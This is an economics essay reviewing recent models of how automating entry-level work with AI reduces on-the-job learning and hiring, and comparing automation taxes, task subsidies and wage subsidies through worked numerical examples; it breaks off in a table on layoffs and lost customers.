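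Suppose that working for an outstanding surgeon would raise a novice's future income by $500,000, and that replacing the novice with a machine would save the surgeon $50,000. If the novice could pay $200,000 for the place, the surgeon would keep it open and both would gain. But the novice can offer only labour, so the surgeon compares the machine only with the work the novice does, and buys the machine. People who had no part in the decision also lose, because the novice will one day teach them less well.

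Ide's September 2025 version gives a rough estimate of the damage. The fall in annual growth of output per person, in percentage points, is

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

where g is the growth rate before AI and a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over. The share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge is x, and θ describes how widely experts differ in skill. T is the length in years of each career stage, first as novice and then as expert. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20 years. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks then lowers growth by about 0.05 points a year, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35.

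The economy also gets a one-time gain from AI, for which Ide borrows existing forecasts. In the first case the gain is 0.71%, but slower growth cancels it within 15 years, and by 2100 output is 2.7% lower than it would have been without AI. In the second case the gain is 7%, but slower growth cancels it within 20 years, and output is 14% lower by 2100.

These figures depend heavily on x, which nobody can measure well. If passing on tacit knowledge accounts for a third of growth instead of 65%, the larger estimate falls from 0.35 points to about 0.09. Ide also assumes that AI only replaces beginners and does not speed up innovation, and he says the exercise is not a forecast. He leaves the estimates out of the main text of his 2026 revision.

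The revision also changes how automation causes harm. Every novice still finds a place, but the best experts take on fewer of them, so the others go to weaker experts and learn less. Growth over each period depends on the number of novices per working expert, raised to the power θ. In Ide's numerical example, automation cuts that number from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, but growth falls from about 30% per ten-year period to about 10%. After some thirty years, the economy produces less than it would have without the automation. People are worse off overall at the example's 4% annual discount rate, though this result depends on how much weight they give the future. Ide chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to predict the effects of AI.

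Studies unrelated to automation suggest that first jobs matter in this way. Oyer, cited by Ide, found that economists who graduated in a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked universities and published less for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover found that young Spaniards whose first employer was large went on to earn more, apparently in part because they learned more there.

The assumption about pay is harder to accept. In Ide's model, the best experts pay novices the least, down to nothing, because their teaching is worth the most. But leading law firms and banks pay beginners more than small firms do. Ide replies that zero pay can also represent very low pay relative to long hours. Leading firms also hire stronger graduates, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, a junior on a high salary could take a pay cut to keep her place, while the model assumes that novices have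 no pay left to give up.

If automation saves the best experts enough time to run more projects, they may instead teach more novices in total, which would raise growth. Ide shows that this can happen when machines are much more productive than novices and supervising the remaining novices does not use up the time saved. He thinks the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because firms that adopt AI have cut junior staff, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the affected novices go instead. If the most respected firms kept or raised their share of novices after automating, his case for intervention would largely disappear.

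If they do lose beginners, Ide suggests taxes or limits on tools that automate entry-level work, subsidies for junior positions with good mentors, and public support for training modelled on medical residencies. Subsidising junior jobs regardless of mentoring would not address the problem, since the number of junior jobs need not fall in his revised model.

### Poaching

The simpler reason managers usually give for not training people is that competitors hire them away. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano describes how professional firms used to cope with this. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered her salary and earned back the cost of training her before she left. If AI does the review, the firm has to pay for her training out of other income, and a rival can still hire her five years later.

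By Becker's reasoning, though, the rival gains nothing by poaching the lawyer, because in a competitive market it has to pay her everything she is worth. The problem is still that she cannot afford to pay for her training, and poaching does not make it worse.

The standard reply to worries about poaching is that many employers do pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke explain in *Beyond Becker* that this makes sense for a firm with some power over wages. Rival firms may be unable to tell how well a lawyer has been trained, or the lawyer may not want to move to another city. In either case, training raises her pay by less than it raises the value of her work. Suppose the trained lawyer from the earlier example is worth $100,000 a year but can get only $90,000 elsewhere. Her firm can keep her for $90,000 and earn $10,000 a year from having trained her. If she stays for eight years,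 the firm gets back the $78,000 it lost because of the minimum wage.

But the same power over wages makes poaching an externality. If she leaves after four years, her first employer has recovered only $40,000 of its $78,000 outlay, and her new employer now earns the $10,000 a year. Over a 30-year career, employers as a group would gain $300,000 from that outlay. A firm that expects her to leave after four years expects to lose $38,000, so it doesn't hire her.

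This seems to justify a subsidy better than a floor on pay does, because employers commonly have some power over wages, even where beginners earn good salaries. The subsidy would have to cover only the part of the training that benefits later employers. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, and suggests that competitors could also share the cost through joint training schemes. A tax on automation is a less direct remedy, since firms would undertrain for this reason even without AI.

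Wage records could show how serious the poaching problem is. Rivals gain little from poaching if trained juniors rarely leave in their first years, or if those who leave are immediately paid what their work is worth. If output jumps soon after training but pay rises slowly over several job moves, that would suggest other employers share in the return on training.

### Knowledge that everybody uses

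Some of what people learn at work also benefits strangers, who could never make a deal with them. A programmer who works out why her code fails may post the answer on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where thousands of others can read it. If an AI assistant gives her the answer privately, she solves her problem but adds nothing to the site for others to read.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this side effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and each makes the other more useful. People who learn about their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge, but nobody considers that contribution when deciding how much effort to put into learning.

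Accurate AI advice reduces the need for effort, so the shared stock of general knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this knowledge can eventually vanish if people readily cut their effort and the advice is accurate enough. People then make worse decisions even though the personal advice remains excellent. Welfare is generally highest at an intermediate level of accuracy, because beyond some point the harm to shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice.

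Loans to trainees and subsidies for their employers don't address this, because the problem is how people work and what they share. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a temporary ban on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Such a cap would be very hard to enforce, and it would give patients and bridge engineers worse advice too. In the model, better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn would also help, without making the AI less accurate.

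*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises two objections to the model. Nobody has measured how far people reduce their effort when AI advice improves, although the predicted collapse depends on it. The model also assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself, which looks especially weak because AI systems can write explanations and prove theorems that other people use. The critique also cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow as partial evidence for the model, but the missing questions may be ones the site had already answered many times.

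In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a reply to the paper, Robbins objects that each generation in the model completely replaces the last. She argues that including older people who keep and pass on what they know would change the model's conclusions about collapse. That is a fair criticism, but older people can only pass on what they once learned, so they may delay collapse rather than prevent it. The best evidence against the model would be a field in which people rely heavily on AI while the knowledge available to everyone keeps improving.

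### Hiring freezes that end on their own

Even a steep fall in junior hiring may be temporary. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that have a fixed number of tasks and divide them between juniors and more productive seniors. Each year some juniors acquire the skill to become seniors, and some people of both kinds leave. In the long run, juniors must replace the seniors who leave, so the number of juniors per senior settles at

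d_h / [(1 − d_l) × q]

where d_h and d_l are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year and q is the share of juniors who qualify. If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave and 10% of juniors qualify, firms need 1.25 juniors for each senior. Productivity does not appear in the formula. AI that makes people more productive can shrink the workforce, but it does not change this ratio in the long run.

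Employment can fluctuate sharply on the way to that point. For example, an industry might have 325 tasks, with 100 seniors who do two each and 125 juniors who do one each. If AI lets each senior do three tasks, only 25 tasks remain for juniors, and their number falls from 125 to 25. As seniors leave with few people to replace them, juniors get work again. Their number rises to about 65 two years later and eventually to about 96, which restores the original ratio of 1.25 juniors per senior. Friebel and colleagues find that after larger shocks, employers can alternate between having too few seniors and too many before hiring stabilises. People who look for their first job during a freeze become a "lost cohort", while those who enter a few years later benefit from the shortage of seniors.

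AI that helps juniors learn faster permanently reduces the number of junior jobs, because each job produces more seniors. If 20% of juniors qualify each year instead of 10%, firms need only 0.63 juniors per senior. A subsidy to restore the old number of junior jobs would train more seniors than firms need.

Friebel and colleagues recommend that managers hire at a steadier rate, particularly where senior staff hired from outside are worth less to the firm than people it has trained itself. Such a firm bears much of the cost of a hiring freeze, so it has its own reasons to follow the advice. Government might still want to help people who missed out on jobs during a freeze, because they were unlucky, but temporary aid would do that better than a permanent tax on automation. The theory would be in doubt if experienced staff became scarce and expensive while firms still refused to hire juniors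 who could replace them.

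## A tax on automation profits paired with a subsidy for new tasks

Pairing a tax on automation profits with a subsidy for new tasks is an idea from a model that Afrouzi and colleagues set out in April 2026. In the model, beginners learn too little, even though none is short of money, because how fast anyone learns depends on what all firms do together. The paper is purely theoretical, and its numbers only illustrate what could happen.

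### How people learn in the model

Take an industry with 100 kinds of task, listed from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Software does the first 40 and people do the other 60. In the model, a worker's skill grows each year at the rate

φ = δ(f − τ*)

where f is the number of tasks the industry performs, τ* is the number that software performs, and δ is the amount that each remaining task adds to learning. If each one adds 0.05 percentage points, skill grows by 3% a year, and somebody with 20 years' experience is about 80% more skilled than a beginner. If software takes over another 20 tasks, growth falls to 2% a year, and the same person ends up only about 50% more skilled. The industry can make up for this by adding 20 new tasks for people to do.

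In the model, only the range of tasks people do affects the speed of learning. A law firm that puts ten more juniors on contract review does not speed up learning, because people in the industry still do the same 60 tasks.

Everyone starts as a worker and decides when to become a manager. In the April version, managers stop learning, so a worker who is learning quickly benefits from waiting and becoming a better-paid manager later. If learning is slow, workers gain little by waiting, so they become managers with hardly more skill than they started with.

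Managers use technology to create new tasks and keep existing ones going. Firms use the same technology, at the same price, to replace workers on old tasks. For example, a partner at a law firm might use AI to design a service for small landlords, while the firm uses it to review the contracts that juniors used to read. The firm automates every task that software can do more cheaply than workers.

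When firms automate an old task or invent a new one, they ignore what people learn from doing it, because each firm is too small to notice its effect on the industry's supply of skilled people. Workers as a group could afford to accept lower pay in return for more tasks, but each worker does best if the others take the pay cut, so nobody offers to take one.

### Two outcomes from the same technology

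Two industries with the same technology and equally able people could end up with very different levels of skill. In one, people do many tasks, learn quickly and remain workers for a long time. This makes skilled labour plentiful and fairly cheap, so firms have less reason to automate and people keep their many tasks. In the other, software does most of the work and people learn little, so they move into management almost at once. The few remaining workers are paid more as a result, which gives firms even more reason to automate.

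Afrouzi and colleagues use a simplified version of the model to prove that such outcomes come in pairs if the industry's capacity for learning is high enough. Once technology is sufficiently cheap, one of the pair is always full automation with no learning, which they call a human-capital trap. If the capacity for learning is low, there may be only one outcome, and learning declines smoothly as technology gets cheaper.

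In the paper's numerical example, people entering the labour market do far better over their lifetimes in the high-learning outcome, but firms earn almost the same profits in both. In the low-learning outcome, firms perform fewer tasks but gain more from automation, which roughly makes up for this. Hourly pay for a given level of skill is lower in the high-learning outcome, so beginners start on less and earn more later, when they have more skill. An industry stuck in the low-learning outcome could therefore have healthy profits, good starting pay and quick promotions, and its employers would have little reason to change.

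In the April paper, cheaper technology makes the good outcome better and the bad one worse. Skilled managers can use cheap technology to create many new tasks, and people become skilled managers by learning from those tasks. Managers who have learned little create few new tasks with it, so when its price falls, firms mainly automate old tasks.

Afrouzi and colleagues changed this account considerably in a revision presented in summer 2026. In April they had compared long-run outcomes without asking whether an economy would stay in them. In the revision they follow an economy over time and find only one possible path from any starting point, although economies that start with different levels of skill can still reach different long-run outcomes.

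The simplest case in the revision with learning of this kind has no managers and a fixed list of tasks. The average worker's skill then settles at

χ / (χ − φ)

times a beginner's, where χ is the share of people who leave the workforce each year. If 4% leave and skill grows by 3% a year, the average worker is four times as skilled as a beginner. If skill grows by 2%, she is only twice as skilled.

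This case can have two steady states in which firms automate some tasks but not all. The one with more learning is unstable. If skill falls slightly, wages rise, firms automate more, and the economy moves towards the steady state with less learning. If skill rises slightly, firms automate less and less until people do every task. The steady state with less learning is stable, and cheaper technology reduces skill there. April's good outcome, which improves as technology gets cheaper, would not last in this case.

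If firms can also use technology to add tasks, the result reverses, and cheaper technology raises skill at the stable steady state. In the full model, which combines both effects, new tasks dominate while technology is expensive and automation dominates once it is very cheap. Whether a fall in price helps or harms learning therefore depends largely on how cheap the technology already is.

### How large the tax and subsidy should be

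Economists often look for the right policy by imagining a planner who runs the whole economy and counts every effect on everyone. Afrouzi and colleagues' planner automates a task only when the machine costs less than (1 − κ) times the worker, where κ (kappa) measures the value of learning that firms ignore. If κ is 0.10 and workers cost $100 per unit of output, the planner waits until the machine costs less than $90, while a firm left to itself would automate at $99.

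The tax has to make the firm behave like the planner. Its size depends on how much profit rises when costs fall, which depends on how strongly customers respond to prices. In the model, η (eta) measures this response. In the numerical example η is 4, so a firm that lowers its price by 1% sells about 4% more, and its most profitable price is a third above cost.

Suppose κ is 0.10 and a law firm sells 3,000 contract reviews at $133.33 each. Each review costs $100 in juniors' time, so the firm makes a profit of $100,000. With software that costs $90 a review, it would charge $120. This 10% price cut would raise sales to 3,000 ÷ 0.9⁴, or about 4,572 reviews. At $30 profit on each, the firm would make about $137,000.

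At a software cost of $90 the planner is indifferent between people and software, so the tax should make the firm indifferent too. It must reduce the $137,000 to $100,000, which takes a rate of 27.1%. In general, profit is proportional to cost raised to the power −(η − 1), and the rate is

T = 1 − (1 − κ)^(η−1)

For this example, 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

If software costs $95, the firm would earn about $117,000 by automating before tax and $85,000 after, so it keeps its juniors. If software costs $50, it would earn $800,000 before tax and $583,000 after, so it automates anyway. The tax prevents only automation that saves too little to make up for the lost learning. Because the tax takes a fixed share of profit, it doesn't change the most profitable price, so a firm that automates sells as many reviews as it would without the tax.

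The subsidy rate comes from the same numbers. The planner gives up $37,000 of profit to keep one task for people, so the learning from one task is worth $37,000. A new task that would earn the firm $100,000 is therefore worth $137,000 to the economy, but the firm will spend at most $100,000 to create it. If the government pays 27.1% of the cost, the firm can spend $137,000 and pay only $100,000 itself. The tax and the subsidy have the same rate because automating an old task and failing to create a new one both leave people with one fewer task to learn from.

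The table below shows the rate for several values of κ and η. The values of κ are illustrative, since the paper does not estimate it. Afrouzi and colleagues chose η = 4 for their example, also without estimating it.

| κ | η = 2 | η = 4 | η = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 49% | 67% |

To estimate κ, economists would have to measure how much faster people learn when their industry gives them one more kind of task, and what the extra skill is worth over their careers. They would also need η, which surely differs between law firms and supermarkets. The right rate also changes over time, and in the April paper it is highest when the economy is closest to the trap.

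### What the subsidy pays for

Press reports have made the subsidy sound like a payment for junior jobs. In the Fortune article *A Nobel economist figured out 60 years ago that people learn best*, Bove (2026) describes the two policies as incentives for firms to "keep employing young workers". He also attributes them to researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The bank published Afrouzi and colleagues' paper in its series in May, but only one of the four economists worked there, and they state that the views are their own.

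But a frontier subsidy goes towards managers and their technology. Suppose a law firm pays a partner $400,000 and spends $100,000 on AI tools to develop and run its service for small landlords. At a rate of 27.1%, the firm receives $135,500, but nothing for the juniors who then do the work. A rival that keeps its juniors on contract review gets no payment for them either, though it has no automation profit to tax.

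Juniors benefit only if the new service gives people work to do. The model assumes it will, because it always adds new tasks at the end of the list where software is least productive. Many real tasks may not be like that. If AI can answer small landlords' questions from the day the service opens, the subsidy pays for a new product but beginners learn nothing from it.

The subsidy would also be very broad. Managers in the model only create and maintain tasks, so the government would pay part of every manager's salary, including those of managers who look after old products. A government that wanted to subsidise only new work would have to separate it from managers' other work, and the model provides no method for doing so.

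The tax may not raise enough to cover the subsidy. Suppose our industry of 100 tasks automates 40 of them and earns an average of $200,000 on each. Its automation profits are $8 million, and the tax raises about $2.2 million. If it costs $137,000 to maintain each of the 100 tasks, the subsidy comes to about $3.7 million and the government is $1.5 million short. If automated tasks earn an average of $500,000 instead, the tax raises $5.4 million and more than covers the subsidy.

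Afrouzi and colleagues assume that lump-sum taxes on households make up any shortfall. The amount of a lump-sum tax does not depend on what people earn or do, so nobody can reduce it by working less. Governments rarely use such taxes because they fall hardest on the poor. If a government used income tax instead, some people might work or train less, an effect the model leaves out.

### Subsidising wages or taxing all technology

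A subsidy for workers' wages would be simpler because it corrects both decisions on its own. If the government pays 10% of the cost of workers who are not managers, juniors' time costs the law firm $90 a review instead of $100. The firm then automates only when software costs less than $90, as the planner wants. A new task for workers also becomes more profitable, so the firm will spend up to $137,000 to create it.

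But the subsidy also changes a decision that firms were already making correctly. Because labour is cheaper, the firm cuts its price on the reviews juniors already do. Before wages adjust, it sells 4,572 of them instead of 3,000, which is 52% more than the planner would choose. The subsidy also raises workers' pay, which affects when they choose to become managers. For these reasons, Afrouzi and colleagues call it second-best, meaning that it improves the outcome but doesn't achieve the best possible one. They still expect large gains from it and prefer it to taxing automation without encouraging new tasks.

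This is the model's closest equivalent to a junior-position subsidy, but it covers the wages of all workers, however long they have been in the job, and pays for jobs that would exist anyway.

A uniform tax on technology, such as a token tax, works less well. A rate of 11.1% raises the cost of $90 software to $100, so the firm makes the right decision about automation. But the tax also raises the cost of creating new tasks, which the planner wants to lower. If it discourages enough new tasks, people could have fewer tasks to learn from than before the tax.

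The table below compares the policies for κ = 0.10 and η = 4, before wages adjust.

| Policy | Firm automates if software costs less than | Most a firm will spend on a new task that earns $100,000 without policy | Sales of work that people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100,000 | Unchanged |
| 27.1% profits tax and frontier subsidy | $90 | $137,000 | Unchanged |
| 10% wage subsidy | $90 | $137,000 | 52% too high |
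| 11.1% tax on all technology | $90 | $100,000, and new tasks cost more to create | Unchanged |

Afrouzi and colleagues do not calculate how much harm the uniform tax would do, but their example suggests it might be small. In that example, technology has a weight of only 5% in creating tasks. If a unit of technology costs about as much as a unit of managers' skill, an 11.1% tax would make new tasks only about half a percent more expensive. That increase would hardly discourage new tasks, though the tax would still fail to encourage them.

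The harm could be greater if firms rely heavily on AI to develop new products. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a finding by Babina and others that firms investing heavily in AI grow mainly through product innovation.

### Whether firms could sell learning to their workers

The case for intervention assumes that everyone learns at the same rate, set by the range of tasks across the industry. But a junior probably learns mostly from what she and her colleagues do at her own firm. A firm that kept contract review for its juniors could advertise better training, pay them less and still attract good applicants. It could set one salary for all of them, so they would not have to organise a joint pay cut. Becker's argument would apply again, and the firm would have a reason to take the value of learning into account.

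A possible reply, from Afrouzi and colleagues' summer revision, is that firms cannot commit to a promise of varied work. A firm might promise three years of it, hire juniors at low pay and then automate the work after six months. Juniors who expect this will not accept lower pay. But large law firms recruit every year and have reputations to protect, so the problem is probably more serious at small or new firms.

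Economists could test this by comparing juniors in the same industry whose firms automated at different times. If juniors at firms that kept more tasks for people learn faster and accept lower pay in return, the market already rewards firms for teaching. If all juniors in the industry learn more slowly, whether or not their own firm automates, the model's assumption becomes much more plausible. The experiment with programmers described earlier, which Afrouzi and colleagues cite in support of their mechanism, cannot settle this because it showed that people learn less when they use AI themselves, not when other firms use it, as the model assumes.

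### When skill falls without a market failure

A loss of skill does not by itself show that firms are ignoring a cost. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) describes an economy in which markets work perfectly and people can borrow freely, but automating junior work can still reduce output in the long run.

Suppose automation saves firms very little. It might cut a junior's pay by $10,000 a year and raise her pay as a senior by the same amount. Her total pay over a career is unchanged, but most people value money now more than money in 20 years, so the career becomes less attractive. Fewer people enter it, and the economy later has fewer experienced workers. Output falls because the people who choose other careers would have produced more over their lives in this one. If automation saves firms a lot, the productivity gain can outweigh this loss.

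People who are already senior when automation arrives gain the most, because they get the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay. Any policy that prevents the loss of output makes somebody worse off, most obviously these seniors. A government might still choose to help future generations at the seniors' expense, but it could not claim to be correcting an externality.

The two theories also predict different patterns of pay. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, automating junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. In Afrouzi and colleagues' low-learning outcome, workers' pay is high for their level of skill and the gap between workers and managers is narrow. Asriyan and colleagues found that, among American industries that adopted robots, those where robots took over mainly junior tasks saw larger falls in employment, a rise in the average age of employees, and pay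 that increased more steeply with age. This fits their theory better, although robots mostly replaced manual work and AI could affect office work differently.

The fall in junior hiring described earlier also offers little support for Afrouzi and colleagues' model, because everyone in the model always has a job. In the model, when firms automate the tasks that beginners used to do, the beginners become managers sooner. It therefore leaves out people who cannot get a first job in law, who are probably the people most politicians have in mind. Including them could strengthen the case for policy, but it might also favour a subsidy for junior jobs over one for managers.

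### Missing estimates and an uncertain destination

Afrouzi and colleagues have not fitted the model to data, so nobody knows whether any real industry is near the trap. When they varied several of the assumed values one at a time, two outcomes still existed over some range of technology prices. Faster workforce turnover widened the gap between the two outcomes. The gap narrowed when technology could more easily replace managers in creating new tasks, because managers' skill then mattered less.

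That last result matters for AI. The main example assumes that technology and managers' skill are poor substitutes for each other, so cheap technology creates few new tasks without skilled people. If AI can increasingly design new services by itself, an industry loses less when its managers have learned little. The learning that firms ignore would then be worth less, so the right tax would probably be lower.

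In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) fits a related model to data from a large set of LinkedIn profiles. In her model, young people can choose a different first occupation when automation reduces the prospects of one, which softens the effect of automation on relative wages and spreads the gains more evenly among people with different skills. Afrouzi and colleagues' model has only one career, so it may overstate the harm to beginners who could learn something useful elsewhere. But Gaur also finds that automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the jobs further up the same career.

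The April paper does not show that the economy would reach the best outcome, even with the right tax and subsidy rates. The proof assumes that wages are already those the planner would choose, then shows that the tax and subsidy lead firms and workers to make the planner's choices. This establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but does not rule out a bad one under the same tax and subsidy. That gap is awkward because the paper is about economies that can settle into either.

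The summer revision makes this less worrying, because an economy without the policy has only one path from any starting point. In one version, at intermediate technology prices, the planner also reaches high learning from starting points where a market economy would fall into low learning. But the economy moves slowly between steady states, so a government that waited until senior staff were scarce would probably spend many years rebuilding skill.

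The revision also limits when the tax is useful. In the full model, once technology is cheap enough, even the planner automates everything and lets people stop learning. In the simpler case with a fixed list of tasks, firms and the planner also agree when technology is very expensive, because neither automates anything. Afrouzi and colleagues conclude that firms make the wrong choices only at intermediate prices. The case for the tax and the subsidy could therefore be temporary, and nobody has estimated when it would begin or end. If AI gets cheaper quickly, a legislature might pass the tax when it is no longer justified.

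Erik Hurst, one of the four economists, does not recommend taxing AI at present. In the Richmond Fed's *Artificial Intelligence and the Entry-Level Worker* (2026), a podcast interview from August, he said "you don't want to tax AI" because a tax might slow productivity growth. Over the medium run, he expects beginners to gain more from new tasks than they lose from the disappearance of old ones. He would have government monitor which workers AI replaces and which it helps. He thinks it will be five to ten years before economists can begin to test theories like his against labour-market data.

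## Other economic arguments for and against taxing automation

Economists who favour taxing automation often have aims other than preserving skill. Some want to help workers who cannot retrain. Others want to stop layoffs from depriving firms of customers, or to correct a tax code that favours machines over people. Each aim calls for a different tax rate over a different period, so a study that supports one of these taxes may not support a tax meant to keep beginners learning. All of these taxes face an objection dating from 1971, that taxing what firms use in production makes the economy produce less than it could.

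### Why governments usually avoid taxing inputs

Diamond and Mirrlees showed in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971) that a government that needs revenue or wants to redistribute income should generally tax what people earn and buy rather than what firms buy from each other.

Suppose a contract review costs a law firm $100 with juniors and $90 with software, and competition forces firms to charge clients exactly what the review costs. If the government taxes the software at $5 a review, firms still use it and charge $95. A $5 sales tax on reviews would have raised the same money from the same clients. If the tax on software is $15, firms go back to juniors and charge $100. The government then collects nothing, and work that could have been done for $90 costs $100. With a $10 sales tax, clients would also pay $100, but firms would keep the software and the government would have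 $10 per review to spend on the juniors.

Sales and income taxes cause losses of their own, because people work and buy less. A tax on inputs adds another loss without achieving anything that the other taxes could not. This conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The government can tax or subsidise everything people buy and sell, at any rate it likes. It could, for instance, tax a plumber's wages at a different rate from a lawyer's even if they earn the same.
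- It has already set those taxes at the best rates.
- Firms earn no profit beyond a normal return, or the government collects it.
- Production does not directly harm or benefit people outside the firm, as pollution does.

The skill-based argument for a tax drops the last assumption, because it treats lost learning as a harm to people outside the firm. Most of the other arguments for a tax drop one of the first two assumptions.

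### Workers who cannot retrain

Income tax usually depends on how much people earn, not on their occupation. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) shows how this can justify a robot tax. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive.

Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and a non-routine worker earns $50. The government wants to help people who earn $40,000 a year, which takes the routine worker 2,000 hours. The non-routine worker can earn that in 800 hours, so if the help is generous enough, she will cut her hours and claim it too. A robot tax narrows the pay gap by keeping up demand for routine work. If the wages become $22 and $48, the routine worker earns $44,000 in the same hours, and the non-routine worker needs 917 hours to match him. She then has less reason to cut her hours, so the government can offer more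 generous help without prompting her to do so.

The drawback is that firms use fewer robots than is efficient. In the December 2020 revision of their paper, Rebelo and colleagues weigh the two effects in a model fitted to American data. They find that the best tax is 5.1% of the price of robots in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade, 0.6% in the one after, and zero from then on.

The tax ends because young people can still choose their occupation. In the model, people who took up routine work years ago can't change occupation, so helping them does not affect what they trained for. A promise to help future routine workers would draw more young people into jobs that robots will soon do. The government therefore plans to be less generous to people who choose routine work later. Rebelo and colleagues point out that it may not keep to this plan, because every later decade will have routine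 workers who can no longer change occupation, and a government that cares about them will want to tax robots again.

This treats beginners in nearly the opposite way to the skill-based proposal. In the model, people acquire their skills before they start work, and the government tries to steer them away from tasks that machines can do.

Other estimates of this kind of tax are also low. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) reviews a study by Costinot and Werning that favours a small robot tax but finds little gain from it when income taxes are well designed. It also reviews a study by Thuemmel, in which the best policy is to subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. However, the gain from taxing robots differently from other equipment is negligible if the government also adjusts income tax. Bastani and Waldenström do not think robot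 taxes are a plausible part of a well-designed tax system in the near future, partly because officials would have to distinguish robots from similar machines.

Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best robot tax is zero because the harm from discouraging investment outweighs the gain in equality. But they compare only long-run outcomes, after the economy has fully adjusted, a stage at which Rebelo and colleagues also see no case for a tax. Nakatani and Miyamoto's result therefore does not count against a tax during the first thirty years.

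### When AI lowers the pay of office workers

Rebelo and colleagues use "robots" to mean anything that replaces routine workers and helps the others. Language models may have a different effect if they replace lawyers and programmers but not plumbers. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide workers into cognitive and manual. They assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to that of manual workers, while ordinary machines raise it.

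As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, the reasoning behind the robot tax supports a subsidy for AI. Lawyers on $100 an hour might work less to qualify for help meant for plumbers on $40, and they have less reason to do this if AI lowers their pay. But if AI lowers their pay to $30, the government will want to help lawyers instead, and plumbers could cut their hours to qualify. The government should then tax AI to raise lawyers' relative pay, and subsidise ordinary machines and manual work.

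The formal condition for the turning point in Growiec and colleagues' model is that manual workers would gain by claiming the treatment meant for cognitive workers. They describe it as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, which can mislead because nobody in the model can change from one kind of worker to the other.

Lawyers and programmers still generally earn more than manual workers, so by this argument governments should subsidise AI today. The model also doesn't give a tax rate or a date for the switch. Workers in the model compare whole lifetimes, so the best policy is either a tax in every period or a subsidy in every period. A tax on AI might raise pay for junior legal work, but the model leaves out how people learn to do that work.

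### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Both of these arguments involve giving up some output for the sake of equality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, favour a tax even if the government does not care about equality.

A bookkeeper replaced by software may need several years to find and learn another occupation. Her income falls at first and later partly recovers. She would like to borrow against her later income, but banks are reluctant to lend to people without jobs, so she has to cut her spending sharply. She might therefore prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 in five years. The firm that automates her job uses the market interest rate to compare present and future money. At 4%, it treats $1,000 now as equal to about $1,220 in five years.

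A firm's savings from automation arrive over many years, while much of a displaced worker's loss comes at the start, when she needs money most. The firm therefore automates too soon. Beraja and Zorzi show that, in theory, a tax on automation combined with labour-market programmes can make displaced workers better off and leave other workers no worse off.

Diamond and Mirrlees expected their result to hold for consumers who can save but not borrow, so limits on borrowing alone do not refute it. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government also cannot get enough money to displaced workers when they need it. If it could lend to the bookkeeper or pay her adequate benefits, it would not need the tax.

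When Beraja and Zorzi fit a fuller model to American data, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, it takes 22 years instead of 16 to complete half of the automation. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%, presumably because they start work in a less productive economy. Beginners therefore lose slightly, although the model does not include anything they might learn from tasks that people keep doing for longer.

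The government could instead pay the average displaced worker about $20,000 to provide the same benefit. Beraja and Zorzi note that this would cost far more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supports workers who lose their jobs because of imports. But these payments transfer money between people, whereas slower automation reduces output. The high cost therefore doesn't show that the tax is better, unless raising the money does as much damage as slowing automation.

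### Customers lost through layoffs

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that too much automation harms the firms that automate as well as their workers. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces its rivals' sales along with its own.

Take an industry in which each worker earns $60,000 and AI can do the job for $18,000, which saves $42,000. Fitting AI into the firm's work costs almost nothing for the easiest job, and the cost rises steadily to $60,000 for the hardest. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and people who are laid off recover only 30% of their lost pay. In the model, the industry's loss of sales from each layoff is

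ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where λ is the share of income that workers spend on its products, η is the share of lost pay they recover and w is the wage. Here the loss is 0.5 × 0.7 × $60,000, or $21,000.

A firm without competitors bears the whole loss of sales from automating a job, so it automates only if integrating the AI costs less than $21,000. One of seven equal firms loses only $3,000 of its own sales, while its six rivals lose the other $18,000, so it automates any job where integration costs less than $39,000. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated job, where ℓ is the whole loss and N is the number of firms, makes each firm take its rivals' loss into account. The table uses the paper's illustrative ratios of costs and spending.

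| Number of firms | Own sales lost per layoff | Share of jobs automated | Profit gained per original job | Corrective tax per automated job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21,000 | 35% | $3,700 | None |
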